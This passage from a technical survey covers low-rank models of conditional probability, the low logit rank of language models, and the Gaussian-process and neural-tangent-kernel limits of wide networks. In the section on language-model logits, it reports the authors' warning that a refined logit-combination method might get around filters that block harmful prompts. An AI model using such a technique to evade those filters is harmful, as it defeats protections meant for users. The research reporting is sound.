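|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 49.5% | 40%, 50%, 10% | 40.2%, 49.6%, 10.2% |
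| High | 49.5% | 10%, 50%, 40% | 10.2%, 49.6%, 40.2% |
| Fault | 1% | 45%, 10%, 45% | 25.2%, 49.6%, 25.2% |

The singular values are 1, 0.42 and 0.08. The 0.42 component separates low readings from high ones, and the 0.08 component separates faults from everything else. Dropping the 0.08 component loses only 3.5% of the dependence, measured by squared singular values excluding the constant component, and the average total variation error is 0.008. After a fault, though, the model gives a steady pressure a probability of about 50%, when the true probability is 10%.

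*Neural Conditional Probability for Uncertainty Quantification* (Kostic, Lounici and colleagues, 2024) proves a bound that explains this. For an input event A and an output event B, truncation changes the probability of B given A by at most the largest omitted singular value times the square root of P(B)/P(A). For a steady pressure after a low reading, the bound is 0.08. After a fault, it is 0.56 because faults are so rare, and the actual error is 0.40.

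The joint distribution determines how fast the singular values fall. If X and Y are jointly Gaussian with correlation c, then s_j = c^j. Keeping every component with a singular value above 0.001 takes ten components, including the constant, at a correlation of 0.5 and 688 at 0.99. A nearly deterministic relationship therefore needs a high rank, even when it is as simple as a straight line.

Kostic and colleagues train two neural networks, one to compute the functions u_j and the other the v_j. Their training loss reaches its minimum at the leading singular functions, and a penalty keeps the networks' outputs orthonormal. The error bound for the trained model has the same factor, the square root of P(B)/P(A). This factor multiplies each of the error terms, which are the largest omitted singular value, a training error, and sampling errors that shrink as 1/√n. A user cannot compute the training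 error because it measures the difference between the networks and the true singular functions, which are unknown.

The theorem also sets a minimum probability for each of A and B, which is 2% at 95% confidence and n = 100,000. The sensor fault has a probability of 1%, so the theorem would apply to it only with about 383,000 observations or more.

Kostic and colleagues tested the method on six synthetic problems with 100,000 samples. They measured error as the largest gap between the true and estimated cumulative distributions, at inputs between the 5th and 95th percentiles. The method had the smallest error on four problems, tied on one and came second on the other. The results are good evidence for ordinary inputs, but they don't cover the rare inputs where the bound is weakest.

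### Low rank in language models

A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each possible next token it computes a logit, which is the logarithm of the token's probability up to a constant shared by all tokens. These logits form a matrix with one row for each text so far (a "history") and one column for each next token. The matrix's rank is at most the width of the model's internal vectors, because the model computes each row linearly from one such vector. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) found that this limit does not explain the errors of the models it tested. The best approximation of rank 2,560, the width of a model with 2.8 billion parameters, fitted the sampled next-token frequencies far better than any of the trained models did.

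Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, studied a larger matrix whose rank is not limited in this way by the model's width. Each row is a history, and each column pairs a further piece of text, called a "future", with a token. The entry is the token's logit after the history followed by the future. They used up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures from sources such as Wikipedia, and kept the 50 most likely tokens after each future. The models were OLMo-1b, OLMo-7b, Llama-1b, Mamba-1.4b and Gemma-1b.

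The singular values fell roughly as a power of their position. For most of the matrices, the exponent was slightly above ½. Above that threshold, a fixed rank achieves a given relative error however large the matrix becomes. The exponent was 0.536 for the trained OLMo-7b and 0.374 for an untrained OLMo-1b, so the structure comes from training and not from the architecture alone.

This pattern was found by measurement, and no theorem derives it from the smoothness of a kernel. The decay is also much slower than in the kernel examples. If the power law for OLMo-7b continued indefinitely, a rank of 500 would leave out about 61% of the matrix's squared size, not counting the largest singular value. Leaving out only 10% would take a rank of about 40 trillion, compared with 2 for Brownian motion.

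The structure still has practical consequences. Golowich and colleagues generated continuations of 50 Wikipedia prompts by combining a model's logits for nonsense prompts. These predictions were closer to the model's own predictions than an earlier training checkpoint's were. But finding the right combination required queries that contained the target prompt. The researchers warn that a refined version of the method might get around filters that block harmful prompts.

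A language model with an exact rank of m would be equivalent to a machine that stores m numbers, multiplies them at each new token by a matrix that depends on the token, and computes the next logits linearly from the result. Golowich and colleagues proved that an algorithm can learn such a model to within ε in total variation, using a number of logit queries polynomial in m, the vocabulary size, the sequence length and 1/ε. Sampled text alone is not enough in the worst case, because even a rank-2 model can encode noisy parity, a learning problem that researchers widely believe to be intractable.

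Their follow-up, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), extends the guarantee to models whose logits are only close to low rank on average. The average error at rank m must be at most m^(−C) for a sufficiently large constant C. On the model OLMo2-1b, the measured error fell as m^(−0.1), so halving it requires about a thousand times the rank. Ignoring constants, even C = 1 would require an error of at most 0.001 at rank 1,000, where the measured power law gives 0.5. The theorem therefore does not yet apply to the language models that motivated it.

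The learning algorithm also needs logit queries because it combines logits linearly, which can magnify errors in the probabilities of rare events that are too small to detect from samples. Suppose one model gives two tokens logits of 40 and 0, and another gives them 40 and 20. The second token has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ in the first model and 2 × 10⁻⁹ in the second, so a million samples from either would almost certainly not include it. Dividing all the logits by 40 changes these probabilities to 27% and 38%.

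### Small distances and rare events

Even where a theorem applies, the distance used to bound the error may allow large relative errors. For example, if an event has a true probability of 0.0001, a model that is within 0.01 of the truth could assign it a probability of 0.01, which is 100 times the true value.

| Distance | Where it appears | Probability the model may give the event |
|---|---|---|
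| L2, for an event in a region of volume 0.01 | PSD densities | 0 to 0.0011 |
| MMD, for a non-negative kernel with k(y, y) = 1 | Conditional mean embeddings, at a single input | 0 to at least 0.0072 |
| Total variation | Learned language models of low logit rank | 0 to 0.0101 |
| KL divergence of the model from the truth | Measured fit of low-rank logits | 10⁻⁴⁸ to 0.0105 |

A finite KL divergence rules out assigning the event a probability of exactly zero, but it weights the error in the event's log probability by 0.0001, so even an enormous error adds little to the divergence. The KL divergences measured for language models are also averages over many contexts and include only the 50 most likely tokens after each future.

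For rare events, we need a bound on relative error, and Rudi and Ciliberto's result on reducing the number of centres comes close to providing one. At every x in the cube, the reduced density differs from the original p(x) by at most ε² + ε√p(x). With ε = 0.001, a density of 0.0001 changes by at most 11%, and a smaller ε requires only logarithmically more centres. But the bound covers just the difference between the reduced model and the original PSD model. If the original was learned from data, its own error at that point may be much larger.

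## When does a neural network behave as a Gaussian process or a kernel machine?

A neural network with one hidden layer outputs a weighted sum of many simple nonlinear functions, called hidden units. Training adjusts the units as well as the weights, so the basis functions depend on the training data and the theorems of the earlier sections do not apply directly. They do apply in two limits as the number of hidden units, the width H, goes to infinity. A randomly initialised network becomes a Gaussian process, and a network trained by gradient descent becomes a kernel machine if its output has the right scale.

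### The Gaussian process at initialisation

Consider the network

f(x) = (1/√H) Σ_i a_i g(w_i·x)

where the sum runs over the H hidden units, g is a fixed nonlinear function called the activation, and the weights a_i and w_i start as independent standard Gaussian draws. At a given input, the H terms are independent random numbers with the same distribution and mean zero. By the central limit theorem, their scaled sum is approximately Gaussian, and the same holds jointly for the outputs at any finite set of inputs. Radford Neal proved this in 1996.

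To find the covariance, multiply f(x) by f(x') and average over the random weights. Products of terms from two different units average to zero, which leaves

NNGP kernel: K(x, x') = E[g(w·x) g(w·x')]

Halverson notes in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that this covariance is exact at every width H, but the distribution is Gaussian only when H is large.

In one of Halverson's examples, the hidden units are proportional to cosine waves. With one input variable, the units can be √2 cos(w_i x + b_i), with phases b_i drawn uniformly between 0 and 2π. The NNGP kernel is then exp(−(x − x')²/2), the squared-exponential kernel with length-scale 1. These units are Rahimi and Recht's random Fourier features, so the initial network is a random combination of H random waves.

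The same argument applies to deeper networks layer by layer, since the kernel of one layer determines the covariance of the next layer's inputs. Similar limits hold for convolutional networks as the number of channels grows, and for attention networks as the number of heads grows.

### Gradient descent as kernel regression

Suppose the loss is half the sum of squared errors on the training data and gradient descent takes very small steps. Each parameter θ_p then changes at the rate −Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i) ∂f(x_i)/∂θ_p. By the chain rule, the output at any input x changes at the rate

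df(x)/dt = −Σ_i Θ(x, x_i) (f(x_i) − y_i)

where Θ(x, x') is the sum over all parameters of ∂f(x)/∂θ_p times ∂f(x')/∂θ_p. Jacot and colleagues introduced this function, the neural tangent kernel (NTK), in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). The equation holds for any network, but Θ depends on the current parameters and so changes during training.

With one hidden layer, the derivative with respect to a_i is g(w_i·x)/√H, and the derivative with respect to w_i is a_i g'(w_i·x) x/√H. Multiplying these at two inputs and summing gives an average over the H units. By the law of large numbers, the average approaches

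NTK: Θ(x, x') = K(x, x') + (x·x') E[g'(w·x) g'(w·x')]

The first term comes from training the output weights and the second from training the hidden units. In the cosine example, with the phases held fixed, the NTK is (1 + xx') exp(−(x − x')²/2). *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) gives the recursion for deeper networks, in which each layer multiplies the NTK of the layer below by an average of products of g' and adds its own NNGP kernel.

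If Θ keeps its initial value throughout training, the equation for f is linear. After long training its solution is

f_∞(x) = f_0(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f_0(X))

where f_0 is the initial network and X stands for the n training inputs. The average over random initialisations is Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ y, which is kernel ridge regression with kernel Θ and no penalty. Stopping early has an effect similar to a penalty. By time t, the network has fitted a fraction 1 − exp(−st) of the component along an eigenvector of Θ(X, X) with eigenvalue s, so it has hardly begun to fit components with small eigenvalues.

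### Why the weights barely move

The kernel stays nearly fixed in a wide network because tiny changes to all the weights are enough to fit the data. In a network of width H, each output weight has a gradient of order 1/√H, and gradient descent moves it by a similar amount. Each move changes the output by about 1/√H × 1/√H = 1/H, so the H moves together change it by an amount that does not shrink with width. The weights start with a typical size of 1, so their relative change goes to zero as H grows.

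For example, suppose training must raise the cosine network's output at x = 1 by 2. Since Θ(1, 1) = 2, gradient descent changes each output weight by about √2 cos(w_i + b_i)/√H. The change is at most 0.14 with 100 hidden units and 0.014 with 10,000. This calculation treats the network as linear in its weights. The second-order terms it neglects are about 1/√H × (1/√H)² per unit, or 1/√H over all H units.

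Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) proved in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that deep networks also stay within order 1/√H of their linear approximation if the learning rate is below a threshold. They trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 images of handwritten digits and measured how far the weights moved. The relative change was of order 1/√H in the first and last layers and 1/H in the layers between. The change in the NTK scaled closer to 1/H than to the theoretical upper bound of 1/√H.

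A linearised network is a finite-rank model. Its basis functions are the partial derivatives of the initial network's output with respect to each parameter, so its rank is at most the number of parameters. The random initialisation determines these functions, and training only chooses their coefficients.

Narrow models can also reach this fixed-kernel regime. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) shows that almost any model with adjustable parameters can do so if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large constant. With a multiplier of 1,000, parameter changes a thousand times smaller have the same effect on the output, so the model stays close to its linear approximation.

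### Scalings that keep feature learning

A network in the fixed-kernel regime does not learn features, because its hidden units barely change. Dividing the sum by H instead of √H gives a different limit, called the mean-field limit. Each output weight then has a gradient of order 1/H, so H weights must each move by order 1 to change the output by 1. Training needs a higher learning rate to compensate for the smaller gradients, and with that rate the hidden units change substantially at any width.

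Halverson works out the general case for networks of any depth, dividing the usual output by an extra factor H^q and setting the learning rate so that predictions change at a speed independent of the width H. The inputs to the hidden units then change at a speed proportional to H^(q−½). The fixed-kernel regime has q = 0, so with 10,000 units per layer the features change at a hundredth of the speed they would have at q = ½. Only q = ½ preserves feature learning at infinite width without its speed growing with H.

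Halverson also requires that the learning rate not depend on width. For deep networks, this determines how the initial weights and the layers must scale, which gives the maximal update parameterisation. Engineers use it to preserve feature learning as they make models larger.

In the mean-field limit with one hidden layer, the network's state is a distribution over pairs (a, w), one for each hidden unit. Huang and Deng describe the differential equation for how this distribution changes during training. The tangent kernel changes too, so no kernel chosen in advance describes the trained network. The initial output also shrinks as 1/√H, so the Gaussian process at initialisation disappears. Infinite width can therefore justify using the kernel theorems only with the right scaling.

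### An ensemble is not automatically a posterior

A common way to estimate a network's uncertainty is to train several copies from different random initialisations and measure how much their predictions differ. In the fixed-kernel limit, the trained predictions at each input are exactly Gaussian, because the trained network f_∞ is a linear function of the initial network f_0, which is a Gaussian process. Lee and colleagues showed that this distribution is generally not the posterior of any probabilistic model.

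The reason is that the initial network f_0 has covariance K, but gradient descent corrects it with a different kernel, Θ. If f_0 had covariance Θ, each trained network f_∞ would be an exact draw from the noise-free posterior with prior kernel Θ. The two kernels can be proportional in special cases, such as a network with a linear activation and no biases, but in general they are not.

One useful exception is to freeze the hidden layers and train only the output weights. The second term of the NTK then disappears, so Θ equals K, and each trained network is a draw from the exact posterior under the NNGP prior. However, all the features remain random.

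The table compares the three distributions for the cosine network after a single noise-free observation of 2 at x = 1.

| Distribution of the prediction at x = 2 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior with the NNGP prior (only output weights trained) | 1.21 | 0.63 |
| Ensemble with all weights trained | 1.82 | 0.72 |
| Posterior with the NTK prior | 1.82 | 3.34 |

The ensemble has the same mean as the NTK posterior but less than half its standard deviation. In the noise-free case, the ensemble's variance always lies between the NNGP and NTK posterior variances. It cannot fall below the NNGP posterior variance, because that is the smallest error with which any weighted sum of f_0(X) can predict f_0(x). *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) proved that it cannot exceed the NTK posterior variance.

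They also proposed a correction that supplies the missing variance. For the cosine network, the correction is the sum over hidden units of v_i times the derivative of f(x) with respect to w_i at initialisation, where each v_i is a fresh Gaussian draw. This random function has covariance Θ − K, so adding it to the network and leaving it untrained gives f_0 the covariance Θ. The trained networks then become draws from the NTK posterior as H grows. To allow for observation noise, the user also adds random noise to the training outputs and penalises the weights. The extra computation is negligible. In experiments with finite-width networks, the corrected ensembles could outperform ordinary ones on inputs unlike the training data.

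A corrected ensemble still depends on its prior. In the cosine example, the NTK prior has variance 1 + x² at input x, so the wide interval at x = 2 partly reflects an assumption that the function's variance grows with distance from zero.

For classification, *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) treats each wide trained network as the most probable function under a prior whose mean depends on the initialisation. An ensemble therefore shows how this function varies with the prior mean, not the posterior uncertainty under any one prior. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) likewise says that the distribution of an unmodified wide ensemble "permits no Bayesian posterior interpretation".

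### How fast finite networks approach the limits

The limits do not show how wide a network must be for its output to be close to Gaussian, so recent theorems measure the distance between the output and its Gaussian limit in several ways. The quadratic Wasserstein distance, W2, is the smallest root-mean-square gap between two random outputs over all ways of drawing them jointly. W1 uses the average gap instead. The convex distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same convex set.

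Basteri and Trevisan published a bound of order 1/√H on the W2 distance between a randomly initialised network of any depth and its Gaussian limit. With one hidden layer, once the hidden weights are fixed, the output at an input x is exactly Gaussian, with a variance V equal to the average of g(w_i·x)² over the hidden units. V fluctuates around K(x, x) by an amount of order 1/√H. In the cosine network, V has a standard deviation of 0.71/√H, and the W2 distance is at most that, or 0.0071 with 10,000 units. The true distance can be smaller, because values of V above and below K(x, x) partly cancel. Trevisan obtained a rate of 1/H when the limiting kernel matrix is invertible.

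These results compare the network with its limit at a finite set of n inputs. In *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence*, Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar (2026) showed that the constant in Basteri and Trevisan's bound grows at most as √n, under a condition they verified for polynomial activations. The bound on the total error is then of order √(n/H), where H is the number of hidden units. With 10,000 inputs and 10,000 hidden units, that bound is of order 1, even though the error per input is still of order 1/√H.

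They used the error per input to bound the largest gap anywhere in a closed, bounded region, again at the rate 1/√H. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer and polynomial activations, which excludes the activations in common use. Favaro and colleagues had already covered smooth activations and any depth in 2025, with a distance that also compares derivatives, but their rate for whole functions on a ball is slower, at H^(−1/8). For a finite set of inputs with an invertible kernel matrix, they obtained a rate of 1/√H in the convex distance.

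Several results from 2026 allow non-Gaussian initial weights whose distributions have enough finite moments. Celli (2026), in *Wide neural networks with general weights*, proved a rate of 1/√H in the convex distance for finite sets of inputs. The theorem requires Gaussian biases (random constants added to the inputs of each unit) and conditions on the activation and the limiting covariance.

In *Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Approximation for Deep Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Ross (2026) prove a W1 bound that requires no condition on the limiting covariance, but the power of H in the bound is divided by six with each hidden layer. They presume that the best possible power is ½ and attribute most of the shortfall to their method of proof.

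Giovagnini, Kotitsas and Romito (2026), in *Universality in Deep Neural Networks*, bound the stronger distance W2 for smooth, bounded activations. Their introduction gives a rate of about H^(−1/4), but the formula in their theorem implies H^(−1/8) for networks with two or more hidden layers. *Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs* (2026) gives explicit Wasserstein bounds for a broader class of network computations, including some to which a layer-by-layer central limit theorem does not apply.

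All of these results concern untrained networks. *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes* (Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan, 2025) extends the theory to networks trained by gradient descent. For one hidden layer of width H, the squared W2 distance between the trained output at a test input and its Gaussian limit is of order (log H)/H. The activation and its derivative must be bounded, which excludes ReLU, max(0, z). The bound still holds if training time grows as a power of H, but it does not hold uniformly over all training times.

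The width needed can still be very large, because the main term of the bound contains 1/λ³, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting NTK matrix on the training inputs. For the cosine network's kernel, λ is 1.14 when the training inputs are 1 and 2. Moving the second input to 1.1 reduces λ to 0.013 and multiplies 1/λ³ by about 700,000. Small eigenvalues therefore weaken this guarantee, even though they make a kernel easy to approximate at low rank.

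Mosig García and colleagues tested how the distance to the Gaussian limit depends on width by training 10,000 networks at each of several widths from 2 to 256. The distance fell roughly as a power of the width. Each network had only one training point, so the experiment could not show how the error depends on dataset size. They suspect their rate is not the best possible, since untrained networks approach their limit faster.

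The next table leaves out logarithmic factors except in the last row. Its final column shows how many times wider a network must be to halve the bound.

| Network | Initial weights | Compared on | Distance | Rate | Width factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, any depth | Gaussian | Finite set of inputs | W2 | H^(−1/2) | 4 |
| Untrained, any depth, invertible kernel matrix | Gaussian | Finite set of inputs | W2 | H^(−1) | 2 |
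| Untrained, any depth, smooth activation | Gaussian | Whole functions on a ball | W2 | H^(−1/8) | 256 |
| Untrained, one hidden layer, polynomial activation | Gaussian | Whole functions on a bounded region | W2 | H^(−1/2) | 4 |
| Untrained, any depth, extra conditions | General | Finite set of inputs | Convex | H^(−1/2) | 4 |
| Untrained, two hidden layers, no covariance condition | General | Finite set of inputs | W1 | about H^(−1/36) | about 69 billion |
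| Trained, one hidden layer | Gaussian | One input | W2 | (log H/H)^(1/2) | slightly over 4 |

### Depth relative to width

The rates for deep networks hold at a fixed depth, and their constants can grow quickly with depth. Giovagnini and colleagues credit Hanin with showing that the relevant quantity is the ratio of depth to width.

In a ReLU network without biases, the output at one input is Gaussian once the hidden weights are fixed, with a variance V that depends on those weights. If every hidden layer has H units and the weights are scaled to keep the average of V the same at every depth, each hidden layer multiplies V by an independent random factor with mean 1 and variance 5/H. After L hidden layers, the variance of V divided by its squared mean is (1 + 5/H)^L − 1, which is about 5L/H when L/H is small. The output is close to Gaussian only if this number is close to zero.

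| Hidden layers L | H = 100 | H = 1,000 | H = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 1.65 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 130 | 0.65 | 0.051 |

The output of a network with 100 units per layer is nearly Gaussian with two hidden layers but far from Gaussian with twenty. With twenty layers, its kurtosis (a measure of heavy tails) is about 8, compared with 3 for a Gaussian.

Celli proved bounds of order L/H for ReLU networks at a single input, with suitable weight and bias variances. But the theorem for general activations and weights requires depth to grow no faster than the cube root of log₂ H. Ignoring constants, that is fewer than three layers at a width of one million. Celli notes that this condition is not sharp in several special cases, so L/H is probably a better guide for networks like the one in the table.

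### Corrections at finite width

For untrained networks with one hidden layer of large but finite width H, Halverson derives the leading non-Gaussian correction, which is proportional to 1/H. In the cosine network, the kurtosis of the output at one input is exactly 3 + 1.5/H, or 3.015 with 100 units.

*Loop Corrections in Random Feature Models* (Kim, 2026) calculates the corresponding correction to prediction errors when the hidden layers stay frozen and ridge regression fits the output weights. A finite network's random kernel matrix K̂ fluctuates around its average G. The predictions depend on the inverse of K̂ + γI, where γ is the ridge penalty, expressed on the same scale as the kernel matrix. Because inversion is nonlinear, the average error of many random networks differs from the error computed with the average kernel.

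With one training point, the squared training error is γ²y²/(K̂ + γ)². In the cosine network, K̂ has mean 1 and variance 0.5/H. Expanding the error around this mean shows that fluctuations in K̂ raise the average error by a fraction of about 1.5/(H(1 + γ)²), or about 1.2% when γ = 0.1 and H = 100 units.

The effect of finite width on test error also depends on how fluctuations in the training kernel matrix correlate with fluctuations in the kernel values between training and test inputs. When Kim left these correlations out, the corrected training error stayed accurate but the corrected test error did not.

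The 1/H correction assumes a fixed dataset, depth and penalty. Kim found that its accuracy depends on the size of the matrix (G + γI)⁻¹(K̂ − G), not just on width. If G has small eigenvalues and the penalty is weak, this matrix can be large even in a wide network, and the formula becomes inaccurate. The formula also omits changes in the hidden layers, so it can't be used to estimate how far training moves the kernel of a fully trained network.

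## How well do kernel predictions match trained networks?

If training leaves a network's tangent kernel unchanged, kernel theory predicts which parts of a function the network learns first, how its error falls with more data, and its final outputs. Experiments have confirmed these predictions for wide, shallow networks on simple tasks. Convolutional networks trained in the usual way often do better than their kernels, and the difference can grow with depth and dataset size.

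### Which components are learned first

Let r be the vector of training errors f(x_i) − y_i. The fixed-kernel equation from the last section gives dr/dt = −Θ(X, X) r, so the component of r along an eigenvector of Θ(X, X) with eigenvalue s_j shrinks as exp(−s_j t). For a large random sample of inputs, the leading eigenvalues s_j are close to nλ_j, and their eigenvectors are close to the values of the kernel's eigenfunctions at the data points. The network therefore learns the eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues first. These are usually the smoothest, so a network should learn the broad shape of a function before its fine detail, a tendency called spectral bias.

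The differences in learning speed are large. For inputs on a circle, the eigenvalues of a ReLU network's NTK fall roughly as 1/l² for waves with l cycles. When the error in the one-cycle wave has dropped to 1% of its initial value, 95% of the error in the ten-cycle wave remains. On a d-dimensional sphere (the surface of a ball in d + 1 dimensions), the eigenfunctions are the spherical harmonics, which are polynomials grouped by degree. *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* (Geifman et al., 2020) shows that the time to learn a harmonic of degree l grows as l^(d+1). On a ten-dimensional sphere, a harmonic of twice the degree therefore takes about 2,000 times as long to learn.

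The time grows at the same rate for the Laplace kernel, but exponentially with the degree for the squared-exponential kernel. This explains why, in an earlier experiment by Belkin and colleagues, neural networks and the Laplace kernel needed similar numbers of steps to fit randomly labelled data.

### A kernel as rough as the Laplace kernel

For inputs on a sphere, the NTK of a fully connected ReLU network with biases has the same RKHS as the Laplace kernel. Geifman and colleagues proved this for one hidden layer, and Chen and Xu (2020), in *Deep Neural Tangent Kernel and Laplace Kernel Have the Same RKHS*, extended it to any depth. The two norms differ by at most constant factors, so both kernels require the same smoothness of functions in the space, but their predictions are not identical.

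Bietti and Bach (2020), in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*, traced this to how the kernel behaves when its two inputs nearly coincide. On a sphere, both kernels depend only on u = x·x', and as u approaches 1, both differ from their maximum by an amount proportional to √(1 − u). This amount is proportional to the distance between the inputs, so each kernel has a kink where the inputs coincide. Extra ReLU layers change the size of the kink but not the exponent ½, which determines how fast the eigenvalues fall.

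The eigenvalue for degree l falls as l^(−(d+1)), and the number of harmonics up to degree l grows as l^d. In order of size, the eigenvalues therefore satisfy

λ_j of order j^(−(d+1)/d)

which is the rate for a Matérn kernel with α = ½. The sum of the eigenvalues after the first m falls only as m^(−1/d). On a ten-dimensional sphere, halving this sum takes 2^10, or about 1,000, times the rank. A low-rank approximation to the NTK is therefore expensive unless the data lie near a surface of much lower dimension.

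If only the output weights are trained, the relevant kernel is the NNGP kernel, which is smoother. Its first irregular term is proportional to (1 − u)^(3/2), so its eigenvalues decay like those of a Matérn kernel with α = 3/2. Halving the tail on the same sphere then requires increasing the rank about tenfold. Training the hidden layers as well, in the fixed-kernel regime, therefore lets the network easily learn rougher functions too.

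Depth still affects the constants. For a network with L hidden layers, Chen and Xu's expansion implies that the NTK, scaled to equal 1 for identical inputs, is about 1 − (L/2π)‖x − x'‖ for nearby inputs. A Laplace kernel with length-scale 2π/L has the same slope at zero distance. That length-scale is 6.3 for one hidden layer and 0.63 for ten, on a sphere where points are at most 2 apart. Deeper networks therefore put relatively more weight on fine detail, even though the rate of decay stays the same.

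Without biases, the NTK of a network with one hidden layer has zero eigenvalues for all odd degrees from 3 upwards, so in the fixed-kernel regime the network cannot learn a cubic harmonic, however much data it is trained on.

In experiments on real datasets, Geifman and colleagues found that the NTK and the Laplace kernel performed almost identically. The infinite-width theory of fully connected networks therefore produces a kernel that behaves much like the Laplace kernel, which statisticians already had.

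### Predicting the error from the spectrum

Convergence rates describe only how fast the error eventually falls as the sample grows. *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan, 2020) derives an approximate formula for the average error at a given sample size. *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2020) extends the formula to noisy data.

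The formula needs the kernel's eigenvalues λ_j, the true function's coefficients θ_j on the eigenfunctions, the noise variance σ² and the penalty ρ. The first step is to solve for an effective penalty R:

R = nρ + Σ_j Rλ_j/(R + nλ_j)

The mean squared error, averaged over datasets, is then

error = [Σ_j (R/(R + nλ_j))² θ_j² + σ²q] / (1 − q)

where q is the sum of nλ_j²/(R + nλ_j)². The fraction R/(R + nλ_j), the part of component j that remains unlearned on average, is 1 minus the earlier shrinkage factor ν_j, with R in place of σ². Even if ρ is zero, as in a network trained until it fits the data exactly, R stays positive when the kernel has infinitely many eigenvalues. The components too small to learn act as a penalty on the others.

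In the simplest case, a kernel has 100 equal eigenvalues that add up to 1, the true function has mean square 1, and σ² is 0.1. The formula gives these errors:

| Observations n | No penalty | nρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 90 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| 99 | 9.91 | 0.27 |
| 110 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Without a penalty, more data increases the prediction error until it peaks at n = 100, where the model has just enough freedom to fit the noise exactly. Setting nρ equal to the noise variance removes the peak and is the best choice in this model at every sample size. Kernels whose eigenvalues fall slowly are less prone to such peaks because their many small eigenvalues act as a penalty.

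The derivation uses the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered materials. Bordelon and colleagues obtained the same noise-free result by adding one observation at a time and averaging the numerator and denominator of a fraction separately. Neither derivation gives a worst-case guarantee, so confidence in the formula has to come from experiments.

Kernel theory predicts that high-dimensional functions are learned in stages. A sphere in 30 dimensions has 30 harmonics of degree 1, 464 of degree 2, 4,930 of degree 3 and 40,455 of degree 4. Harmonics of the same degree share an eigenvalue, so the error in each group starts to fall only when there are about as many observations as harmonics in the group. With 1,000 observations, a kernel machine has learned the linear part and is learning the quadratic part, but has learned little of the cubic part.

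Bordelon and colleagues tested the formula on networks with 30-dimensional inputs and one hidden layer of 10,000 units. When the true function contained harmonics of a single degree, the test errors closely followed the formula. A narrower network, with 500 units in each hidden layer, could learn a quadratic function only after about 200 examples, as predicted. The formula also matched a network trained on subsets of 8,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with the eigenvalues and coefficients computed from the images.

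For real data, the coefficients θ_j can matter more than the eigenvalues. Canatar and colleagues compared two digit-recognition tasks, telling 0 from 1 and telling 8 from 9. The kernel's eigenvalues were almost the same for both sets of images, but the first task was easier because more of its target function lay along the leading eigenfunctions. Canatar and colleagues call this property task-model alignment.

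Even with 50,000 hidden units, the networks' measured errors differed from the formula's predictions at large sample sizes, because random variation from the finite width became a significant part of the error. A network wide enough to match the formula on a small dataset can therefore be too narrow to match it on a large one.

The spectrum also predicts how the error scales with data. Without noise or a penalty, if θ_j² falls as j^(−a) and λ_j as j^(−b), the error falls as n^(−min(a − 1, 2b)). For a function of smoothness β on a d-dimensional sphere, a − 1 is about 2β/d. With β = 1 and d = 10, halving the error takes about 32 times as much data. A trained network whose error falls much faster on the same task cannot be behaving like this kernel.

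### Kernels against networks on images

Arora, Du and colleagues ran the first large test of the infinite-width prediction on natural images in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019). They found an efficient way to compute the NTK of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. They then compared these kernels with ordinary networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The networks had 1,024 channels per layer, the convolutional equivalent of width. To keep the comparison fair, they trained the networks with the squared loss and without data augmentation, batch normalisation or weight decay.

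The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly. The "pooled" versions average over all positions in the image before the final layer, and the "flattened" versions keep the positions separate.

| Layers | Flattened network | Flattened kernel | Pooled network | Pooled kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0 | 64.5 | 63.8 | 70.5 |
| 4 | 60.2 | 65.5 | 80.9 | 75.9 |
| 6 | 64.1 | 66.0 | 83.8 | 76.7 |
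| 11 | 69.5 | 65.9 | 82.9 | 77.4 |
| 21 | 75.6 | 64.1 | 83.3 | 77.1 |

Arora and colleagues put the gap between the best networks and the best kernels at 5 to 6 percentage points, but the gap depends strongly on architecture. Shallow kernels were more accurate than the corresponding networks. In the flattened versions, going from 3 to 21 layers raised the network's accuracy by nearly 16 points but did not improve the kernel's.

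They also proved that a sufficiently wide fully connected network, with a small multiplier on its output, makes nearly the same prediction as its NTK even after unlimited training. For ten hidden layers, the theorem requires on the order of 10^10 units per layer, ignoring constants and a logarithm, just to bring the initial kernel within about 10% of its limit. This width is sufficient and probably far more than necessary, but the theorem gives no guarantee for networks with 1,024 channels.

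Aitchison (2019), in *Why bigger is not always better*, proposed that infinite Bayesian networks underperform because they cannot adapt their internal representation to the data. Their kernel depends only on the architecture and settings such as the weight variance.

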